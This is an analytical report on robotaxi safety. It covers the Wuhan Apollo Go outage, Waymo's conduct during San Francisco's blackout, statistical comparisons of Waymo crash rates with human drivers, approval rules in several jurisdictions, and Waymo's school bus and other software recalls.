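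On the evening of 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis stopped across Wuhan. They were run by Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm, according to Caixin Global (2026), and later blamed a suspected system failure. That could mean a fault in the cars, in a central computer or in the connection between them.

The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) reports that the taxis did not pull over, and that some stopped in the middle lane of ring roads. Fortune reports that passengers waited up to two hours. They could open the doors, but some hesitated to step out into heavy traffic, according to GDN Online. Police reported no injuries, although *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) mentions online videos of stationary taxis that other vehicles had hit from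 behind.

Extra remote workers would not have helped if the fault had cut their connection to the cars or left the cars unable to move. To protect against such a common-cause failure, each car needs a simple backup system that can drive it to the roadside without the main software or a network connection. Engineers can test this by disconnecting a car from the company's computers in traffic on a test track. They also need to check that one faulty update or central command cannot disable both the main system and the backup.

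### What firefighters and police have asked for

A stopped taxi can obstruct emergency crews in ways its passengers may not notice. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes three fire department responses that Waymo taxis obstructed during the December blackout. Firefighters had to move one taxi at the burning substation before more crews could get through. A second taxi blocked a fire crew on its way to another blaze. A third stopped an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late.

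The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times in about five hours. The calls took more than two and a half hours in total, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The power cut that stranded the taxis was also causing emergencies, so the hotline failed when the emergency services most needed it. Dispatchers were already handling about 40% more calls than on an average day.

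Firefighters who find a taxi in their way first try to direct it with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's external microphone. If remote staff can't move it, they may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. This can work, but it takes a firefighter away from the fire. Waymo knows of two occasions during the blackout when first responders moved its taxis. The city has records of at least four incidents and believes there were more, because crews were too busy to report them all.

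The San Francisco agencies want California to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet. They want to comment on drafts, test the plans in joint exercises, and see how many taxis stop, where and for how long. Waymo disclosed its December totals voluntarily but claims confidentiality for its regular stoppage data. It told the regulator that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that needed new rules in that proceeding, citing the changes it had already made and its round-the-clock incident team. It also says it has trained more than 25,000 first responders to deal with its vehicles.

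The city's case for seeing the data is stronger than the company's case for withholding it. Planners need to know whether stopped taxis tend to block fire stations or bus routes, which a citywide total doesn't show. The city agencies admit that they cannot separate the harm done by taxis from that done by the power cut using their own records. Waymo's detailed records would help to settle that question, possibly in the company's favour.

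The fire and emergency departments also want their "avoid the area" notices to feed directly into Waymo's software, so that taxis stay away from a fire without a phone call. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's representative said at a hearing in March 2026 that he could not commit to this. At the second fire, a taxi blocked the crew even though Waymo had already received two such notices from the city.

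A California law, AB 1777, gave companies until 1 July 2026 to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. That would have saved the dispatchers a lot of time in December, but a quick answer does not guarantee that the road will soon be clear. The city's deputy fire chief, Patrick Rabbitt, told the hearing that remote staff sometimes answer but cannot move the car. A joint exercise should measure the time from the firefighters' first call until a fire engine can get past.

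## What the crash record of driverless taxis shows

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That is enough to compare them with human drivers for most kinds of crash, though not for deaths. Researchers using police records, federal crash reports and insurance claims all find that the taxis crash less often than human drivers do on the streets the taxis serve. They disagree about the size of the difference, and almost none of their evidence covers other companies.

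### Waymo's figures and the counts behind them

Waymo publishes its crash rates on its Safety Impact web page, beside an estimate of how often human drivers would have crashed over the same distance in the same areas. The taxis had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against a human benchmark of 3.77. A crash counts if anyone was hurt, inside or outside the taxi, regardless of who caused it. The page gives most results as percentages and differences, but readers can calculate the approximate counts from them.

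| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag inflated in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The 95% figure therefore depends on three crashes, one in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. Statisticians use the Poisson distribution, which describes how counts of rare, independent events vary by chance, to estimate how much luck could have affected such a small number. The taxis would have three or fewer serious crashes only 2.5% of the time if their true average over this distance were 8.8, and three or more only 2.5% of the time if it were 0.6. Those two averages are the limits of the 95% confidence interval, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%.

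That interval accounts for chance but not for counting errors. Waymo includes a crash in this category only if a police report records a serious injury or a death, and it marks the crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the report in time. If three unknown cases were in fact serious, the count would double and the reduction would fall to 90%.

Delays in obtaining reports could matter, because the crash count seems to have stopped rising. Hawkins (2026) reports that over its first 170 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, which also works out at about three crashes. Human drivers would have had about 20 more over the next 100 million miles, but Waymo apparently recorded none. That may be luck, since at Waymo's earlier rate there was about a one in six chance of having no crashes over that distance.

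### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo's analysts start from police crash records and official mileage estimates for the counties where the taxis run. They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways, because the comparison covers surface streets.

They then adjust for location. Suppose human drivers crash twice per million miles in a city's suburbs and six times in its centre, and do 80% of their driving in the suburbs. Their average across the city is 2.8, but the fair benchmark for a taxi fleet that does half its driving in the centre is 4. Waymo makes the same calculation by dividing each city into a fine grid. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Human drivers crash more often late at night, so if the taxis do a larger share of their driving then, the benchmark is too low, which is unfair to Waymo.

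The next correction is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that police records miss 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo raises the human injury rate by nearly half. Without this correction, the human benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and the taxis would still have 74% fewer. Waymo does not correct the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, although police records probably miss some of those crashes too.

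Analysts also have to count crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but both drivers' miles go into the total. In 2022, Americans had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, and those crashes involved 3.3 vehicles per million miles. A taxi fleet's rate counts every taxi that crashes, so the second figure is the right comparison. Using the first would understate the human crash rate by over 40%.

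Even with these corrections, Waymo's benchmark is all drivers on the road, not the taxi drivers it is replacing. Waymo says no public data cover both the crashes and the mileage of taxi or ride-hailing drivers. The comparison therefore does not show whether a good professional driver would do better than Waymo's cars.

### An outside check

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), excluded the automated vehicles' crashes that an ordinary driver would not have reported, instead of estimating how many human crashes went unreported. The IIHS is a research body funded by American insurers.

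The researchers began with 1,692 federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. They then excluded those that happened off public roads, those in which a person was driving, and those that were hardly crashes, such as a parking barrier coming down on a car. For the remaining 736, they read the company's account and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or company name. They judged 78% too minor to report.

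Of the remaining crashes, 64 involved a Waymo with no driver. Over 50 million miles, that is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Engadget's figure of roughly 65% probably comes from this comparison. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The researchers relied on their own judgement and on accounts written by the companies, which is the obvious weakness. But their errors would have to be very large to reverse the result. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 reportable crashes. The researchers set aside 308 driverless Waymo incidents as too minor, and even if they should have counted 100 of those, the total would be 164.

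The results differed a great deal between cities.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The excess in Austin means very little because Waymo had driven only 555,000 driverless miles there. Two crashes over that distance are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.4 to 13 per million miles. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in the city and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than its benchmark.

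San Francisco supplied 25 crashes, and the reduction there could be anything from 4% to 58%, allowing for chance. The human data may partly explain this result. Injury crashes make up about half of the police-reported crashes in the San Francisco figures but less than a third in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor crashes never reach San Francisco's records. Waymo (2025) says that California's police data systematically miss crashes without injuries. The human figures also cover the whole urban area, including Oakland, while the taxis stayed mostly in the city.

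IIHS researchers estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo estimates 6.71, more than five times as many. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap. Waymo also counts more injuries from its own taxis' crashes than IIHS does, so their estimates of how much the taxis reduce injury crashes are much closer, at 76% for IIHS and 90% for Waymo. Comparing Waymo's rate from one source with the human rate from the other is therefore misleading. IIHS's estimate deserves more weight because it is more cautious, although it is still a preprint and covers less than a fifth of the miles Waymo has now driven.

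### What the insurance claims add

Insurance records do not depend on police reports. In *Do autonomous vehicles outperform latest-generation human-driven vehicles?*, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), a team from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those of human drivers. According to Waymo, the taxis had 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries.

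The modern brakes and warning systems in Waymo's taxis explain little of the difference. When the study compared the taxis with human-driven cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

However, liability claims do not measure quite the same thing as crashes. People usually claim against the party they hold responsible, so a taxi that often braked for no reason and got hit from behind might generate few claims. Waymo also took part in the study. The study is useful mainly because it uses different records than IIHS did and still finds a large reduction.

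### Which crashes are rarer

Waymo's figures for individual crash types show where the reduction comes from.

| Type of injury crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at a junction | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
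| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Junction crashes account for almost half of the injury crashes avoided. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, found the same 96% reduction over 56.7 million miles, with an interval from 87% to 99%. It found no crash type in which the taxis did significantly worse than human drivers.

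Rear-end crashes fell least, which makes sense because a driver has little control over the car behind. In two-vehicle crashes in the IIHS study, driverless Waymos ran into the back of another vehicle twice, compared with about 22 times expected for human drivers. Other vehicles ran into the back of a Waymo 13 times, compared with about 22 expected if humans had been driving. The second difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the suspicion that the taxis' cautious driving makes other people hit them more often.

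Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that injured someone or inflated an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. An earlier Understanding AI review of 45 serious crashes found that the one most clearly Waymo's fault happened when a front wheel came off a taxi in Austin. A driver might have noticed the wheel wobbling beforehand.

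Studies of crash rates can include only companies that publish their mileage. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, avoids this limit by studying what types of crashes automated vehicles have rather than how often they crash. Jang used a language model to sort companies' descriptions of 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into standard crash types, then compared the driverless incidents with a national sample of crashes by human drivers.

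Two types of crash consistently made up a smaller share of driverless taxis' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share in which one vehicle turns across another's path, typically a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, was 0.23 to 0.46 times the human share. For single-vehicle crashes, it was 0.19 to 0.56 times the human share. The figures vary because different rules were used to decide which crashes were serious enough to include.

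The share of crashes in each category doesn't show how often a fleet crashes. A fleet that crashed ten times as often as human drivers in every category would have the same mix of crashes. Jang's findings are still useful because they agree with the rate studies, in which junction and single-vehicle crashes also fell most.

The language model also introduced errors. It classified the crash type correctly in only 74% of the cases that Jang could check, and its classifications tended to follow the companies' accounts. Physical contact data identified 26 crashes in which the automated vehicle was the striking vehicle, but the model classified only seven of them that way. Jang therefore used the contact data to determine which vehicle struck the other, and found that driverless vehicles were rarely the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes. The finding about turns is less certain than the one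 about single-vehicle crashes because the federal data contain no direct check on it.

Jang also found that tows in the federal data can overstate the severity of driverless crashes, because companies often tow their own cars after minor damage to a sensor. Many analysts treat a tow as a sign of a serious crash, and by that test driverless vehicles seem to have over ten times the normal share of reversing crashes. When Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle, none of the reversing crashes counted as serious.

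### Empty taxis

In Jang's comparison, someone was hurt in 66% of crashes of human-driven cars but only 28% of crashes of driverless ones, a gap of 38 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because more than half of the driverless vehicles were empty, whereas a human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could be hurt. When the driverless vehicle was occupied, 44% of crashes injured someone, which narrows the gap to 22 points. Empty vehicles therefore account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

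Jang's 42% figure concerns how bad a crash is once it has happened, not how often crashes happen, so it does not mean that 42% of Waymo's safety advantage is illusory. If all of Waymo's crashes led to injuries as often as those of Jang's occupied vehicles, its injury rate would rise from 0.67 to about 1.05 per million miles, and the reduction would shrink from 82% to 72%. This rough estimate may be too high or too low, because taxis run at different times and on different routes when they carry passengers than when they are empty.

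Airbags in Waymo's taxis inflated 95% less often than in the human benchmark. Waymo says they inflate whether or not anyone is on board, so the number of passengers does not explain the difference.

Empty driving also adds traffic. Waymo argues that its taxis would have to increase total mileage by more than 80% before they caused more crashes overall. The threshold is higher for trips that a person would otherwise have driven, because at 18% of the human injury rate, the taxis would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replaced. But a taxi ride that replaces a walk or a train journey adds a car to the road, which crash rates per mile do not reflect.

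### Deaths and the 275-million-mile test

RAND's *Driving to Safety* calculated that a fleet needs 275 million miles without a death to show that it is no deadlier than the average American driver. Waymo had driven more than 271 million miles by the end of June, up from about 220 million three months earlier, according to Waymo (2026), so it must have passed 275 million in July.

The match is inconclusive because RAND's figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a man died, according to the website Humanoid Liability. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was giving way to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then struck him and drove off, and he died, Boing Boing (2025) reports. If Waymo has obtained both police reports,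 these are two of its three serious crashes.

According to these accounts, the taxis caused neither death. Analysts still have to count both deaths, because the human rate also includes people who died through someone else's mistake. With two deaths, RAND's method would require about 578 million miles of driving.

RAND's rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it covers the whole country and includes freeways. The IIHS data, which allow a closer comparison, show that human drivers in the four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles off the freeways. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 6% chance of being in two or fewer fatal crashes over that distance.

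That is encouraging but falls just short of the usual standard of proof, and one more death would raise the 6% to 15%. The estimate of six is also probably too high, because the taxis do much of their driving on slow streets, where crashes kill fewer people. Waymo accepts that it does not yet have enough miles, and it does not publish a separate death rate.

More such cases are appearing as the fleet grows. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and threw him against a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026) reports that about two weeks earlier, a car in Los Angeles hit a woman pushing a cart across the street, critically injuring her, and then swerved into a Waymo. Whether such a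 crash enters Waymo's record depends partly on where the taxi is at the time.

### What the crash counts leave out

Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, so it cannot settle the dispute over California's freeway ban. It is also limited to five metropolitan areas, none of which gets much snow. It excludes the Dallas death because Waymo does not yet include that city. The totals combine every software release since 2020, so a recent release would have to be much worse than its predecessors for the overall figures to show it.

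Other harms do not involve a collision and need to be counted separately. Hawkins reports that some safety advocates call Waymo's data incomplete. The crash rate does not include the ambulance that a taxi delayed by 40 minutes during San Francisco's blackout, or a taxi that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child.

Critics sometimes judge the taxis by a city's overall record instead. Streetsblog (2026) points out that 109 pedestrians died in Phoenix in 2023, up from 80 in 2019, although Waymo had operated there since 2020. These figures are a fair reply to the claim that robotaxis have already made cities safe, but they are very weak evidence about the taxis themselves. In 2023, Waymo drove 6.5 million driverless miles in Phoenix, while human drivers covered about 24 billion miles off the freeways. The taxis' share was roughly one mile in 3,700, too small to visibly raise or lower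 the city's total.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese operators

The favourable evidence is only about Waymo. Calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven as well as the number of crashes. Companies must report crashes to federal regulators but not the distance they drive, and Waymo is the only one that publishes its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

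How Zoox compares with human drivers depends on how many miles its cars drove. The IIHS researchers found ten Zoox crashes that a person would probably have reported. That would be more than twice the human rate if the cars had driven 1 million miles, but about a quarter of it if they had driven 10 million. The researchers classed none of the ten crashes as driverless, so we can learn little from them about how the vehicles perform alone.

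The study counted 41 reportable driverless crashes for Cruise and 64 for Waymo. Cruise vehicles were the main contributor in 22% of their crashes and Waymo vehicles in 16% of theirs, but the numbers are small and the companies drove in different places. Cruise's record is still a reason not to assume that a competitor's cars will perform like Waymo's.

Jang's method does not need mileage, but it cannot be used to assess Tesla's taxis because its data on human drivers end in 2024 and Tesla's pilot began in June 2025. Even in the years Jang covers, Waymo accounted for 79% of the driverless crashes under the broader definition and all but one under the narrower.

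Tesla could support its claim of no injuries with a fairly small number of miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles. By the zero-event formula, about 920,000 driverless miles there without an injury crash would be enough to show that Tesla's taxis did better than human drivers. Tesla would have to publish the distance, leave out miles with a monitor on board, and count every injury, including those it blamed on others.

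The American studies provide no evidence about services in China, such as Baidu's Apollo Go, because the federal reports cover only crashes on American roads. The stoppage in Wuhan showed that many of Baidu's taxis can fail together, but not how often they hit people. To compare them with human drivers, researchers would need the company's crash data, its driverless mileage and the crash rate of human drivers on the same streets.

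## Approving driverless taxis and correcting faults after launch

A crash record like Waymo's takes years of carrying passengers to build up, so the decision to allow driverless taxis on the road has to be made without one. In the United States, the company makes much of that decision itself. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, states decide whether the vehicles may run without a driver, and NHTSA looks for defects afterwards.

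### What an American company has to show

The federal standards cover equipment such as brakes, mirrors, lights and seat belts. A manufacturer declares that its vehicle complies and can then sell it without NHTSA approving the design. None of these standards tests how well software drives, because Congress and NHTSA left driving ability to the states, which examine human drivers. An ADS is both part of the vehicle and its driver, so a company can meet every one of these standards without showing the federal government that its software can drive.

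State rules vary. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and serving the public. A second state agency licenses paid rides. Texas began requiring a state authorisation in 2026, but relies largely on the company's own declaration that its vehicles meet the conditions. Texas also bars its cities from making their own rules for automated vehicles.

California can also withdraw part of a permission. Rules adopted in April 2026 let its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) place targeted restrictions on a fleet's operations and let police cite companies for their cars' traffic violations, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Kelety's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the DMV used the first power for its freeway ban that November, days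 after the construction-zone incident near Burlingame and another in which a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol cars. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, although California's order did not apply there.

### Zoox's exemption and Tesla's certificate

Waymo fits its equipment to conventional cars, which have a steering wheel and pedals, so it has little difficulty meeting the federal standards. Zoox and Tesla have built taxis without those controls and have taken different approaches to getting them onto the road.

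Federal law lets NHTSA exempt a manufacturer from particular standards for up to 2,500 vehicles a year. One ground is an equivalent level of safety, meaning that the vehicle as a whole is at least as safe as one that complies. In 2026 NHTSA granted Zoox an exemption that was the first of its kind and allows it to charge for rides in Las Vegas, the Los Angeles Times reports. Zoox had earlier tried to certify the vehicle itself. NHTSA investigated that self-certification and closed the case in August 2025, when it gave Zoox a narrower exemption for demonstrations.

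Tesla certified the Cybercab itself and began offering rides in Austin about a month after Zoox received its commercial exemption. NHTSA opened an audit the next day, according to the Associated Press (2026). The audit covers about 1,000 vehicles, although only 45 were registered in Texas at the time. The agency wants the technical data behind the certificate and wants to know whether Tesla assumed that some standards do not apply. A company might reason, for example, that a rule about the driver's mirrors does not apply to a car with no driver. That may be a sensible reading of an old rule, but under self-certification the regulator may not learn of it until the cars are already carrying passengers.

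Neither dispute is mainly about driving. Even if Tesla's paperwork is perfect, the public would learn only that the Cybercab meets the equipment standards that apply to it, not how it responds to a pedestrian at night.

NHTSA is rewriting the standards that assume a human driver, including those for brake pedals and mirrors, to remove what it calls "unnecessary barriers" to purpose-built taxis. This work was still under way when the Cybercab launched. The changes would reduce the need for exemptions, but removing the requirement for a brake pedal does not create a test for the software that controls the brakes.

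### Approval before launch elsewhere

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must be satisfied that a vehicle can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it before the vehicle can count as self-driving. The government must set safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. A company must take responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a service with nobody in charge on board also needs a licensed operator. The government planned to bring the full system into force in 2027, with permits for trial passenger services before then.

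In the European Union, a manufacturer needs type approval, for which a national authority examines the design before sale. The EU's 2022 rules for automated driving systems add tests and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety. They initially limited approvals to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year, and member states still decide where the vehicles may operate.

Many countries also base their approvals on United Nations vehicle regulations. The UN's first regulation on automated driving, Regulation 157, covers Level 3 lane keeping. A UN working party has drafted a broader regulation for automated driving systems and sent it for a vote in June 2026. The draft would require a safety case, an audit, tests and in-service monitoring.

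China issues permits for driverless taxis in stages. National ministries decide which vehicles may enter pilot programmes, and cities let companies move from testing with a safety driver to driverless rides and then to charging fares.

| Place | Who must be shown what before launch | Who is liable for a crash |
|---|---|---|
| United States | NHTSA sees evidence in advance only for an exemption; some states ask for it before issuing a permit | State law decides; claims usually go to the operator or manufacturer |
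| Britain, under the 2024 Act | The government, that the vehicle drives safely and legally by itself | The insurer pays the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| European Union | A national authority, that the design and the company's safety management meet the rules | National law decides; a manufacturer can also be liable for defective software |
| UN draft regulation | An approval authority, that the safety case, audit and tests are satisfactory | Left to national law |
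| China | Ministries and city governments, that the vehicle has passed each stage | Local rules vary; in Shenzhen, the owner or manager of a driverless car pays and can recover from its maker |

Injured pedestrians fare best under Britain's arrangement, because they do not have to prove which line of code was wrong before being paid. An American victim may have to sue several companies. Waymo is the obvious defendant when it owns the car, writes the software and runs the service, but liability is more open to dispute when Avride built the taxi and Uber dispatched it.

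Prior approval can stop a poor system from launching, but it may not prevent later faults, because an approved taxi's software keeps changing. Waymo had been carrying the public for about five years when an update caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses.

### The school buses of Atlanta and Austin

All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around its front, near children getting off, and along its other side past the stop arm. The company had not told the regulator. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that a media report prompted the investigation, which opened on 17 October. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency thought similar incidents had very likely occurred.

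Waymo later explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars were designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting correctly for a school bus would sometimes treat itself as blocking the bus and drive on to clear the road.

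The company's monitoring detected its first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing buses more often and traced the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to issue an urgent fix rather than wait for the next scheduled release, and every affected car received it between 5 and 17 November.

Austin's school district kept its own count from cameras on its buses and wrote to Waymo about 19 incidents since the start of the school year. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) says that in one of them, a student who had just crossed in front of the Waymo was still in the road. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five incidents came after Waymo had assured the district about its software on 5 November. The rollout took until 17 November, so some of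 the cars may still have been running the old software, which weakens these five incidents as evidence against the fix.

The district asked Waymo to keep its taxis off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo by email whether it had done so and whether it would file a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the suspension (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said the company "did not agree with our risk assessment" (Wilkins, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*).

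Waymo had already updated the software in all 3,067 recalled vehicles when it filed the recall on 10 December. The filing put the fault and the remedy on the public record. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. But Austin had already cited a Waymo for a twentieth violation after the company said the problem was fixed, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*. Atlanta's schools had counted six violations.

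A different kind of failure occurred the following month. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. According to NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), three human drivers then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another human driver passed. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the extended stop arms, followed by a fifth human driver. Nobody was hurt. The district reported another Waymo violation two days later, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

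The NTSB is investigating the probable cause of the Austin incidents, but it can only make recommendations, while NHTSA can require a recall. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles after finding that most of the school bus incidents it knew about came after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the remedy was complete. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (*US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). A query is not a finding that the remedy failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents as confidential.

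### What would have shown that the fix worked

"Most" is hard to interpret without the total number of violations. Suppose the cars passed 20 buses illegally in the nine weeks before the fix and 25 in the next 27 school weeks. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen by more than half, so the fix could have reduced the fault without eliminating it.

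Counting incidents in the first weeks would not have shown reliably whether anything had changed either. Nineteen incidents in about three months is roughly 1.5 a week, so if nothing had changed, Austin could have expected about three in the two school weeks between 17 November and 5 December. The chance of seeing one or none would still have been about 20%.

In December 2025, NHTSA used *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to ask Waymo how many times each of its vehicles had met a stopped school bus. It also asked which software version was involved in each incident and what part remote staff played. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer, to a maximum of about $139 million.

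With those figures, the zero-event formula used earlier for mileage also works for buses. If the faulty software wrongly passed one bus in 500, and Waymo wanted to show with 95% confidence that the rate was now below one in 5,000, its cars would have to meet 15,000 stopped buses without a violation. Waymo could gather some of that evidence with safety drivers on board and replay every known violation in simulation with the new software. It would also need to vary the simulated scenes, since the software might handle the recorded bus correctly and still pass one on a wider road or in low sun.

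Peña's comparison with human drivers needs the same kind of count. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before it decided on the recall. The bus cameras could supply a local benchmark, but five human drivers passed the bus on 12 January, which suggests that the benchmark would be low. A taxi could beat the average and still break the law regularly. Because the rule is clear and protects children, a driver who obeys it is a better target.

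The January case also shows why each later violation needs its own explanation. The November update was meant to fix cars driving on because their software judged that they were blocking the bus. On 12 January the car waited and asked a remote agent, who gave the wrong answer, so the update may have worked as designed even though the service failed. To test a remedy for the whole service, Waymo would have to include the remote staff, for example by showing them recorded scenes of buses with their lights flashing and counting the wrong answers. It could also make the car stay put whenever its own cameras detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent says. Waiting for a bus that turns out to be parked delays the car by a minute or two, which is much less serious than driving past one that is loading or unloading children.

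Waymo's claim about citations is more encouraging than its critics allow. At the old rate of 1.5 a week, Austin would have recorded about 30 incidents over the school weeks between March and early November 2026. If the district was still checking its cameras and issuing citations as before, zero citations in that time would be very unlikely unless something had changed. However, this would be evidence that whatever Waymo did by March worked, and it hardly supports the claim that the cars were fixed the previous November.

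Waymo kept driving at school times, but it was reasonable to ask the company to pause until it published a rate of violations per bus. It had published none, and the school district had reported a child in the road. A pause would have left passengers to travel with human drivers, who also pass school buses illegally. Putting safety drivers in the cars during those eight hours a day would have been a fair compromise, and would have let Waymo keep collecting evidence.

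### The child in Santa Monica

The crash of 23 January 2026 is harder for NHTSA to judge than a breach of the school bus law. A Waymo struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. It was drop-off time, and other children and a crossing guard were nearby, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The agency is examining whether the car was cautious enough for such a place, how it is designed to behave near schools (including whether it keeps to speed limits), and what Waymo did after the impact. The NTSB has opened its own inquiry.

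A car can obey the speed limit and still be going too fast for a street full of children. At 25 mph it covers about 11 metres in the second before its brakes take effect. At 15 mph it covers under 7 metres in that time, and its braking distance is about a third as long. Good drivers slow down when they see double-parked cars outside a school, because children are likely to be nearby even if none are visible yet. Under Britain's standard of a careful and competent driver, the manufacturer at least has to consider before launch whether the car is cautious enough, while in the US NHTSA has to decide after a collision whether insufficient caution amounts to a defect.

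### Floods, roadworks and smoke

Three more recalls followed in 2026.

| Hazard | Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did |
|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | December 2025 | 3,067 Waymos | Stopped or slowed, then drove on |
| Flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 Waymos | Slowed, then could drive into standing water |
| Freeway construction | June 2026 | 3,871 Waymos | Could enter closed lanes and continue at speed |
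| Smoke | July 2026 | More than 100 Zoox vehicles | Failed to identify smoke; one drove into an emergency |

No part had broken in any of these cases. The hazards were temporary, so an ordinary map would not have shown them, and human drivers recognise them without special training. Every car running the software had the same weakness. In two of the cases the cars responded correctly at first, but something else in the software then outweighed that response. The same may have happened in the construction recall, where Waymo gave one cause as "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards". Testing only whether a car can detect a hazard would miss faults of this kind. Engineers also need to test what the car does when two requirements conflict, such as staying out of closed lanes and avoiding a stopped lorry.

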